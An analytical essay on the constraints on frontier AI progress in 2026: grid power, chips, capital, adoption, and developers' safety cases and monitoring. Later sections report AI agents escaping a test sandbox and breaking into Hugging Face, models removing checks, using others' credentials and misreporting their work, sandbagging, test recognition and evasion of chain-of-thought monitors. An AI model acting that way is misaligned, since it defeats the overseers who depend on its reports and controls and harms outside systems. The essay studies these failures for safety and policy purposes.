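Local power shortages come sooner. By August 2026, developers had asked to connect more than 1,800 projects in Texas to the grid, about 90% of them data centres. The requests totalled over 474 gigawatts, while the state's record demand is a little over 90, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. That month Governor Greg Abbott told regulators and the grid operator, ERCOT, to stop approving connections for data centres until they had completed an audit, according to Webb (2026), *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans*. Environmental permits resumed on 16 November, but National Law Review found no public sign by 28 November that the pause on connections had ended. ERCOT's findings were due on 10 December.

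Many projects in the queue will never be built. When ERCOT sorted the requests in September, it excluded 373 projects totalling 302.2 gigawatts from its first group study. But the 204 projects it conditionally placed in its top tier came to 66.4 gigawatts, about three quarters of the state's record peak demand.

Some of what people call the energy limit is political. The Texas audit covered power, water, tax incentives and the effects on neighbourhoods, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. None of this concerns whether AI models are aligned. Like a safety pause, Abbott's pause lasted until somebody decided to end it, but a developer can't overrule a governor the way it can lower its own safety standard. Abbott lost his re-election in November to Gina Hinojosa, who had vowed to keep approvals paused until the legislature passed new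 laws. New York has a year-long ban on projects above 50 megawatts, and Amazon dropped plans for four data centres in Northern Virginia after a public outcry, as Tom's Hardware's *Texas lifts freeze on 1,800+ data center projects in Greg Abbott U-turn* reports.

### A 15-gigawatt cluster

Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2, which belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest operating AI data centre in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts. Epoch's earlier study *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the power needs of leading clusters had doubled every year since 2019 and their computing performance every nine months. If the largest cluster went on doubling its power each year, then by September 2030 it would need

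946 MW × 2⁴ = 15,136 MW, or about 15 GW

A single cluster would need about a sixth of Texas's record peak power demand. That is nearly as much as the present capacity of all 93 large AI sites that the IEA tracks, which is 17 gigawatts, up from under 2 two years earlier. The IEA expects these sites to reach about 50 gigawatts when complete, and the cluster would need 30% of that.

Better chips reduce the power needed for a given amount of computing. Performance that doubles every nine months grows about 2.5-fold a year, while power use only doubles, so each watt does about 26% more computing every year. A developer that only doubled its computing each year would need much less than 15 gigawatts. Better algorithms would reduce the power needed further, because they get the same result from less computing. The last column of the table is based on the illustrative assumption that they halve the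 computing needed for a given result every year.

| September | Power doubles yearly | Computing doubles yearly, chips improve | Useful computing doubles yearly, chips and algorithms improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.95 GW | 0.95 GW | 0.95 GW |
| 2027 | 1.9 GW | 1.5 GW | 0.75 GW |
| 2028 | 3.8 GW | 2.4 GW | 0.60 GW |
| 2029 | 7.6 GW | 3.8 GW | 0.47 GW |
| 2030 | 15.1 GW | 6.0 GW | 0.38 GW |

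Energy would hardly be a limit if developers used efficiency gains as the last column shows, but they have used them to build more capable systems instead. As a result, power needs doubled every year even while chips and algorithms were improving. Altman expects this to continue. "I think people will always want more compute if it's cheaper," he said in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025).

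Efficiency softens the effect of a power shortage. If power could grow only 1.5-fold a year instead of doubling, computing would still grow 1.9-fold, compared with 2.5-fold on the old trend. Limited energy therefore acts more to slow growth in computing than to cap it. Consistent with this, IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* (2026) describes rapid growth even as bottlenecks tightened.

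### Buying a way round the grid

Companies that cannot wait for the grid are generating their own power. Computertrends reports that Anthropic is investing $3.4 billion in gas turbines. Turbines are scarce too, so xAI has installed eight generators converted from aircraft engines in Mississippi. An analyst at Rystad Energy told Liu that getting power quickly mattered more than cost or efficiency, and that a data centre with converted generators could be running in two years.

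For companies building AI data centres, the price of electricity matters much less than how soon they can get it. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, estimated that each quarter of delay costs a 1-gigawatt data centre about $10 billion in revenue. At an assumed price of $100 per megawatt-hour, the electricity to run such a site all year costs about $0.9 billion. Its owner could pay double for power for 11 years before the extra cost matched the revenue lost in a single quarter. Huang's company sells the chips, so he has a reason to make delay sound expensive. But even if he overestimated the loss tenfold, a quarter's delay would cost more than the extra expense of paying double for a year.

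Money cannot remove every obstacle to building data centres. Regulators blocked a permit for the gas pipeline meant to supply a large data centre in New Mexico, so Oracle warned its developer in September that it would delay payments if the project was not running on time in 2028. Morgan Stanley expects US data centres to need 97 gigawatts by 2028 and to be 70 gigawatts short, or 33 short counting on-site gas, fuel cells and nuclear projects. Developers will not build 33 gigawatts of data centres they cannot power, so the figure is better read as how far plans exceed the expected power supply.

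Capital might run short before power does. Data-centre investment was $565 billion worldwide in 2025, and the IEA expects another $4 trillion by 2030. If that covers the five years from 2026, it averages $800 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta alone planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% on 2025, according to the Financial Times, though not all of it was for data centres. The IEA's forecast therefore seems to leave little room for spending to keep growing at the recent rate. The hardware cost and power of leading clusters have both doubled every year, so a 15-gigawatt cluster in 2030 would require far more investment than the IEA expects.

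### Memory and other shortages

In October 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Altman why the industry didn't just make more AI chips. "Because we need to make more electrons," Altman replied, meaning electricity. He expected natural gas to ease the shortage in the short term and fusion and solar to dominate in the long term. Eleven months later, he forecast that safety would determine how fast OpenAI moved.

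Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, named a different limit in January 2026: "Right now, it's memory chips, but it'll probably be something else tomorrow" (Albergotti, 2026, *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*). He was referring to high-bandwidth memory, which keeps AI processors supplied with data. He also thought companies' growing secrecy about their research was slowing the field.

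By November, Liu was reporting that power had replaced chips as the bottleneck in the United States, and Tom's Hardware agreed that the real bottleneck was the grid. The IEA's own report is less categorical, listing advanced chip packaging (joining processors and memory into one unit), memory chips and power equipment as bottlenecks that the agency expects to persist in the coming years. Computertrends reports that the shortage of chips and memory could ease in late 2027 or early 2028, but that power is expected to remain a problem for longer.

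These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Chips and powered buildings are useless without each other, so a sensible company orders them to arrive together and spends its next dollar on whichever is further behind. If every company does this, chips and power will stay about equally scarce, and which one seems to be the bottleneck will depend on the region and the month. Hassabis's remark fits this well. An exception for "energy" alone is too narrow, and "things that take years to build" would be more accurate.

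### Do full order books mean that computing still binds?

Chip sales are growing rapidly, whereas they would be expected to suffer from spare computing capacity if safety were the only limit on AI. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026. Data centres provided $107.6 billion of that, 110% more than a year earlier. The company expected revenue of about $130 billion in the following quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what it sells, was 74.8%.

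Nvidia's commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, mainly because of multiyear agreements to buy memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). These agreements suggest that Nvidia may not expect memory to be plentiful soon.

High margins are weaker evidence of scarcity than full order books, because a company with few strong competitors can charge high prices even when supply is ample. Neither shows whether buyers use the chips for training or for serving customers, and Hassabis told Albergotti that Google has to balance the two. Nvidia's order book includes chips for both uses, so it could stay full even if safety concerns delayed every large training run.

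The sales figures do rule out the possibility that safety has made extra computing worthless to developers. Computing and safety could still both limit progress at once, as they do when developers move computing into safety work. To tell which limits training more, we would need to know whether research teams inside the companies are waiting for chips or for permission. The closest evidence is METR's finding that compute would not be a significant bottleneck at Anthropic over the following 12 months. This means that a shortage of chips was unlikely to prevent progress there, though more chips might still have made it faster.

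Limited computing therefore seems to slow developers moderately but constantly. Safety concerns have no effect on a training run until somebody stops it, and during the pause they matter more than any other limit. Which limit is tighter over a whole year depends on how often developers stop for safety reasons and for how long.

### The case that adoption sets the pace

Narayanan, the computer scientist who argued that AI must learn from real work inside organisations, made a broader argument with Sayash Kapoor in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform the economy. They divide progress into stages. Researchers invent methods, such as large language models, and companies turn them into products. People and firms then start using the products, and use spreads as organisations,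 laws and habits adjust. They argue that each stage has its own speed limit and that AI affects the economy only after passing through all of them.

Those who argue that slow adoption limits AI progress cite electric power as their main precedent. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, electricity barely affected productivity. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their factories around production lines, which meant changing the buildings, the organisation of work and the training of workers. Early figures for generative AI show a similar gap between trying a technology and depending on it. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used it, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

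Safety can slow adoption where mistakes have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as assessing the risk that someone will commit a crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. A major reason, they argue, is that nobody can anticipate everything that might go wrong with a more complex model. For example, a sepsis-detection tool made by the health-software company Epic seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One signal it had learned from was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which was no use for warning the doctor.

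Safety also slows down developing such products. A game-playing program can improve within hours by playing against itself, because its mistakes harm no one. Self-driving cars learn in a similar loop, in which better software lets them drive in harder conditions and collect better data. But this took more than two decades, because developers could safely expand the driving only a little at each step.

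This supports the claim that safety limits how quickly AI changes high-stakes work, but it undercuts the claim that OpenAI's progress on alignment sets the pace of AI as a whole. Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if research on AI methods could go arbitrarily fast. On their view, even if OpenAI could monitor a model perfectly, hospitals would still need evidence that it worked, and most other organisations would still take years to reorganise around it. "Safety" also means different things in the two claims. A hospital wants to know how often a tool is wrong about its patients, while OpenAI's leaders worry that a very capable model might pursue aims of its own.

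The argument that slow adoption limits AI progress is weakest where AI companies use their own models. A developer can put a new model to work on its own research as soon as training ends, without waiting for anyone else to reorganise. METR guessed that the use of AI in research accounted for most of Anthropic's recent speed-up. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that self-improvement might speed up progress in methods without limit, though they think a gradual increase in automation is more likely. They also believe that most of AI's risks, like its benefits, come from deployment. People who fear what a model might do inside the company that built it will disagree, and slow adoption elsewhere will do little to reassure them.

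### How fast is adoption now?

More recent figures show faster adoption but not a transformed economy. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of firms using AI, measured by the same US Census Bureau question, rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that pace, about six percentage points a year, half of firms would be using AI in a little under five years, though adoption rarely grows at a constant rate. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

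Altman has moved some way towards the same view. In August 2026, he said he had expected much more disruption soon after GPT-4 appeared in 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). He had assumed that organisations would reinvent their work almost as fast as the models improved. In practice, they first have to change their software, data access, compliance processes, budgets and employees' responsibilities. He thinks the delay is good because it makes the transition smoother.

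Slow adoption does not appear to have limited the use of computing so far, since data centres have enough work and Nvidia has enough orders. Most firms have barely started using AI, but a minority of heavy users can apparently use all the computing capacity the industry builds. Slow adoption therefore affects AI's effect on the economy much more than it affects how capable the next model is.

Slow adoption could also limit AI capability by discouraging investment. Investors are paying for ever larger clusters because they expect customers to eventually earn enough from AI to cover the cost. If the share of companies seeing any effect on profit stays where it is while the cost of a leading cluster doubles each year, investors may at some point refuse to pay for the next one, even if no one has judged the next model unsafe.

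## How does an unsolved safety problem hold back a model?

A model with an unsolved safety problem can still run. It is held back either by the developer's own rules, which may forbid the next step until staff produce enough evidence, or by users' reluctance to trust it with long jobs.

### What a developer has to show at each stage

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, covers a model's research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, which includes training, OpenAI keeps the model in sandboxes, computing environments closed off from the outside world. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the document, adds that OpenAI's frontier training environments have no access to the live internet. Once staff start using the model in their work, they can connect it to the internet, Slack, and the company's code and internal systems.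 Isolation then protects less, so OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on live monitoring. After release, the company must also deal with customers who want to misuse the model.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Evidence OpenAI wants | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Sandboxes, without the live internet | A documented safety argument, with few signs of misaligned behaviour or test recognition | The run waits or stops |
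| Internal use | The internet, Slack, code and internal systems | Alignment tests and live monitoring | Work pauses, or resumes with less access |
| Release | Whatever customers connect it to | Reports on dangerous capabilities and on the safeguards against them | Release waits, or fewer customers get access |

The newest demands at the training stage come from OpenAI. On 28 September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A model gains abilities during a run, so early safety evidence may not hold later. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines include not rewarding models for cheating, keeping tamper-proof records of what agents do, and using a live monitor that can pause a run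 automatically. Developers should also set "blocking thresholds" for how often a model recognises tests. A run could therefore stop because the model recognised tests too often, even if it had done nothing wrong.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that six weeks later, OpenAI already required an approved safety case for every research job in which AI agents generate output. Researchers need continued approval to keep such a job running, because a central system checks the job's permission each time it requests output from a model. Staff or automatic monitors can withdraw permission, which cuts off the job's output within 35 seconds. If the central system fails, no job gets any output.

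Monitoring also uses computing power. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of one) and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this adds 20% to the computing power used by the work being monitored. With a fixed supply of chips, output would fall to 1/1.2, or about 83%, of its earlier level.

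False alarms can also stop harmless work. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert about a serious security violation is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. As an invented example, suppose agents do a million tasks a day, ten of which are real violations, and the monitor catches all ten but also flags one harmless task in a thousand. Staff then face about 1,010 alerts, 99% of them false. If they fail to clear 5% of the false alerts in time, they have to pause about 50 harmless tasks a day. A poor monitor can therefore slow research even when the model behaves well.

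### High, Critical and who decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The thresholds are based on the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk of such harm, and the Critical threshold if it creates an unprecedented kind of threat. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release. One that reaches Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to sell it.

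In self-improvement, a model is rated High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. One sign of a Critical model would be that OpenAI could use it to make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep up that pace for several months.

Before release, OpenAI tests a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, at its most powerful settings. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, which decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, the group also reviews a second report, which lists the ways severe harm could occur and the evidence that the safeguards would prevent each one. The group can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose changes. OpenAI's leadership makes the final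 decision, and a board committee oversees it.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required the company to halt further development of a model with Critical cybersecurity capability until it had specified good enough safeguards. In August 2026, The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework as its models approached or crossed the thresholds. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rates Critical in cybersecurity and High in self-improvement, according to the system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The Critical rating has raised the standard of safeguards that OpenAI has to persuade itself it has met, but it hasn't kept the model off the market.

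Other developers have similar arrangements. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development and a schedule for testing among the shared elements. Anthropic's counterpart is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the 2025 version, Anthropic was to make an "affirmative case" that identified the most pressing risks from models with misaligned goals and explained how it had reduced them, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans*. High-risk cases went to Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses some of the directors. The third version, in force since February 2026, is built around roadmaps for Anthropic's safety work and published Risk Reports, in which the company sets out how dangerous it thinks its models are. So both companies assemble the evidence and also decide whether it is good enough.

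### What goes into a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated step. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the idea to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that AI developers should likewise be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. OpenAI treats a full safety case as an aspiration. It says matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is difficult for AI because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

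In November, OpenAI gave four outside groups access to parts of its research, as announced in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. One of them, Apollo Research, has a team of six working inside the company for four months. Its remit gives a good idea of what a safety case has to establish. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will assess four claims about subversion, meaning a model covertly working against its developers' intentions:

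1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests do not provoke it.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The first three claims are that something is absent. How much weight the second and third deserve depends partly on the fourth, because finding no subversion is much less reassuring if monitors can't detect the reasoning behind it.

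Apollo may publish its conclusions, including unfavourable ones, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complains that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI told NPR that it expects to deepen its relationships with the groups over time. For now, the assessors can make OpenAI's safety cases more credible, but OpenAI still makes the decisions.

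### Three million clean runs

A developer needs only one convincing success to show that a model has a capability, but cannot show in the same way that it lacks a hazardous behaviour. Navaie (2026) draws this distinction in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* and argues that no finite set of tests can establish that a general-purpose model is completely safe, because the model can meet an effectively unlimited range of situations.

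Tests can, however, put a limit on how often a model fails. Suppose it fails with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

With 95% confidence, we can rule out any *p* for which this chance is below 5%. For small *p*, the borderline value comes to

*p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

A thousand test runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 3 in 1,000. To lower that bound to one in a million, a developer needs about 3 million runs without a failure. If the model recognises half of them as tests and the developer discards those, 1.5 million remain and the bound doubles to two in a million.

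If a single failure turns up on run 2,900,000, the developer will want to retrain the model to fix it. Retraining changes the model, so strictly speaking, the count of runs starts again from zero. It is also hard to make the runs independent, since a million variations on the same office task provide little evidence about what the model would do in a situation nobody thought to include.

As models become able to do longer tasks, each test run takes longer. If a run lasts one hour and the developer has 10,000 copies of the model working in parallel, 3 million runs take 12.5 days. If each run lasts ten hours, they take 125 days and ten times as much computing. A developer that wants to release a new model every few months cannot wait that long, and the tests use chips that could have been used for research. Wider use also requires a lower failure rate. If customers give a model 100 million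 tasks a day, a failure rate of one in a million still allows 100 failures a day, and each failure can do more damage when the model is more capable.

Aviation has a much stricter standard. Navaie cites a design target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that by the same method would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight. He uses the target only as an analogy, because AI lacks the well-defined failure modes, historical failure rates and stable behaviour that make it meaningful for aircraft. AI developers instead have to build a safety case from several weaker kinds of evidence.

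Monitoring is the most valuable of these because it can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose a developer shows that the model attempts something dangerous in fewer than one task in 10,000, and that a monitor misses fewer than one attempt in 100. If the two are independent, a dangerous attempt gets through in fewer than one task in a million. By the same rule, the developer needs about 30,000 clean runs to show the first and about 300 staged attempts, all caught, to show the second. That is roughly 30,300 trials instead of 3 million, though with somewhat less confidence in the combined result.

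If the monitor misses one attempt in ten, the model has to be ten times safer to reach the same overall standard, and showing that takes 300,000 runs. This is how confidence in monitoring could hold back progress, as Pachocki predicted. The calculation depends heavily on the model and the monitor failing independently. A model that hid its intentions well might both pass the behaviour tests and fool the monitor, and then the two figures could not be multiplied.

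### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is not new. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a 2025 study in which nine models judged whether 1,000 transcripts came from tests or real use. On transcripts of AI agents at work, the best model scored 0.95 and human reviewers scored 0.996, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models tended to classify too many transcripts as tests.

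OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published on 3 December 2026, says that more capable models are better at spotting inconsistent replies from software tools, artificial data and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular behaviour. A test scenario that seemed real to one generation of models may therefore look fake to the next. According to its system card, GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz notes that the older model was already highly aware of being tested, sometimes without mentioning it in its reasoning. Developers who discard only the runs in which the model mentions a test will therefore keep some they should have discarded.

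A study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, published by OpenAI on 3 November, found that six models were worse at respecting warnings in a test than in similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports gaps of between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. This is the reverse of the obvious fear that models behave well only when they think somebody is watching.

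The models mentioned in their reasoning that they were being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. Their guess about the test's purpose seems to have mattered more than recognizing that it was a test. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the material. A model that expects planted instructions may mistake a genuine warning for one. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases to real ones only roughly, and that six models is a small sample.

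In that study's worst case, discarding every test the model mentioned would leave 16.3% of the runs. A developer would then need about 18.4 million runs, instead of 3 million, to lower the bound to one in a million.

The study also suggests that evaluation awareness can slow progress unnecessarily. A developer who trusted the test would have underestimated how careful these models were, and might have delayed a release over a fault that was less common in real use. The opposite error, overestimating a model's safety, is more dangerous. Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report discusses "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms, for example on a test of dangerous capabilities. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and admits that its measurements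 of this are imperfect.

OpenAI was somewhat reassured that models with better test scores also tended to respect warnings more often in real use. The test could still help pick the safer of two models. But a release decision depends on whether the model is safe enough, and a ranking doesn't show that. Records of real use are better evidence, but they exist only once people are using the model. A company can collect some of them by deploying the model internally, which makes its own staff part of the test.

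### Chains of thought that reveal less

When a model's behaviour in tests is hard to trust, a developer can look at how the model arrived at it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading a model's chain of thought can be far more effective than watching only its actions and answers. The method depends on how OpenAI trains the model. OpenAI rewards good results but tries not to reward or penalise the reasoning itself, so training doesn't directly teach the model to hide bad intentions there. Pachocki gives three reasons why the method is becoming less reliable.

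First, models now mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AI systems. OpenAI has to supervise many of these exchanges, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised. Second, models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and changing it. Third, improved pretraining makes them smarter without any written reasoning, so more of what they do never appears in the text.

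Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* describes an OpenAI-led study that measured the second problem directly in 13 reasoning models from several developers. Across more than 13,000 tasks, the researchers told the models to control their reasoning while solving a problem, for example by avoiding certain words. The models succeeded between 0.1% and about 15.4% of the time, which was good news for monitoring. But the study covered models no newer than GPT-5.2, and the GPT-6.2 system card reports that the new Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

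Researchers disagree about how serious this is. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues warned that changes in training methods, data or scale could weaken chain-of-thought monitoring, and they developed tests to track it. Mowshowitz expects it will soon have little value in the cases that matter most, though he accepts that monitors with access to both a model's reasoning and its actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. Pachocki hopes that better training and monitors with direct access to a model's internal activity can make up for the loss. OpenAI's classifiers already inspect that activity, so weaker chain-of-thought monitoring need not mean weaker monitoring overall. But in December, the UK AI Security Institute warned policymakers that monitoring was advancing too slowly compared with the models, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety*, a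 news digest.

### When a model is too unreliable to use

Safety problems can also limit AI even when no threshold or committee restricts it. Pachocki distinguishes value alignment, which means acting on good principles even in unfamiliar situations, from goal alignment, which means trying to do what somebody asked. He calls work on goal alignment "extremely practically relevant". An agent that pursues the wrong goal or misreports what it did does its job badly, whether or not it could cause a catastrophe.

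According to OpenAI's system card, GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Infobae reports that OpenAI's audits found models that had removed checks that blocked them, used other people's credentials to finish tasks, or made up records without telling the user.

A simple calculation shows how much this can cost. Suppose a job takes a person *T* hours, an agent does it correctly with probability *q*, and a person needs *c* hours to check the result. If the check fails, the person does the whole job. The human time per job is then

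*c* + (1 − *q*) × *T*

If an agent gets a ten-hour job right 80% of the time and a person redoes the failures, the redoing averages two hours per job. When the agent reports its problems honestly, checking its work might take one hour, for a total of three. When it hides them, the checker has to go through everything, which might take six hours, for a total of eight. The agent is equally capable in both cases, but it makes the person 3.3 times as productive in the first and only 1.25 times in the second. Raising the dishonest agent's success rate to 90% would save one hour per job, while getting it to report honestly would save five.

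Hidden faults matter most in long projects, where later work builds on earlier results. If each of 100 experiments has a 1% chance of containing a fault the agent doesn't report, the chance that all 100 are sound is 0.99^100, or about 37%. A research director would have good reason to keep people checking at every stage, which defeats much of the purpose of automating the research. This may explain some of the gap between OpenAI's benchmark results and the much shorter research tasks its models reliably complete without help, though the models' lack of ability probably explains much of it too.

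An unsolved safety problem is a harder limit to remove than a company's rules, because lowering a standard doesn't solve the problem. Customers will also pay for a fix, but only for faults they can see. They will complain about a missing file or a false progress report, but they can't tell when a model behaves well only because its input suggests that somebody is watching.

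## How much have safety problems delayed so far?

Safety problems delayed AI development by weeks in 2026, and a few releases by months. OpenAI stopped much of its most advanced training twice, for two weeks and for 11 days, and held back its largest run until 28 August. Anthropic put off the start of its next model by at least six weeks. If all progress had stopped during those periods, each company would have lost between one and two points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where the best score rises by about 15 points a year.

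### OpenAI's summer of pauses

OpenAI suspended a general-purpose model that it had designed to work on its own for very long periods. The model had recently disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing problem in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during limited internal use, the model took unwanted actions that the company's tests had not predicted. In one case, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, but it also posted them on a public website that hosts a contest for training small language models. Other contestants then used its method in a string of record-setting entries.

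OpenAI withdrew access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember instructions during long jobs, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed low-severity. By 20 July, some staff had been using the model again for several weeks. OpenAI gave no dates for the suspension.

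An attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, had much larger consequences. In July, OpenAI was testing how good its models were at cyberattacks and had switched off safety systems for the test. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model escaped from the test environment and spent three days inside Hugging Face's systems, according to the newsletter AI Central. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 took part in the break-in, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026).

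OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from working on research jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited and more secure way to run code, then decided job by job what could resume. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) discloses that OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI used the time to secure its research environments and extend its monitoring, which had not covered all training and other work in which models used tools.

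On 7 August, OpenAI announced that Astra, an unreleased model, might reach the Critical level of cybersecurity capability. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its models over cyber capabilities. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI therefore slowed down in August both because other models had escaped and because Astra looked capable of doing more damage if it escaped too.

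By 18 August, the two-week pause was over, but OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company was using smaller runs to check how the model behaved and whether the safeguards worked. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the large run restarted on 28 August, while some smaller experimental runs were still waiting. The large run was therefore on hold for at least ten days, or 38 if the hold began on 21 July, when OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

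### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI paused work again on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This time the pause covered reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found ways to escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet, though OpenAI says it found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company made repairs and resumed on 1 October.

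Training restarted without internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

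On 28 September, while the pause was still in force, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. This was a separate decision, though news reports sometimes treated the two as one. OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-6.1 Astra was not among the models whose training it had paused. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also worse about pushing ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools when that might be unsafe. Mowshowitz, who quotes the interview, adds that OpenAI hopes to build later versions by giving the same base model more reinforcement learning. OpenAI therefore lost a release and some of the training behind it, but kept the expensive pretraining.

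### Anthropic, Meta and Google

On 19 August, the day after OpenAI described its pause, Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that both companies were slowing some releases but neither was stopping. Less than two weeks later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It had already revealed in July that Claude had broken into three organisations, which it found by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs.

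Anthropic's longest delay was to the release of Mythos. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in an October post on X that the company had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". During that time, Anthropic described the model as too dangerous for the public.

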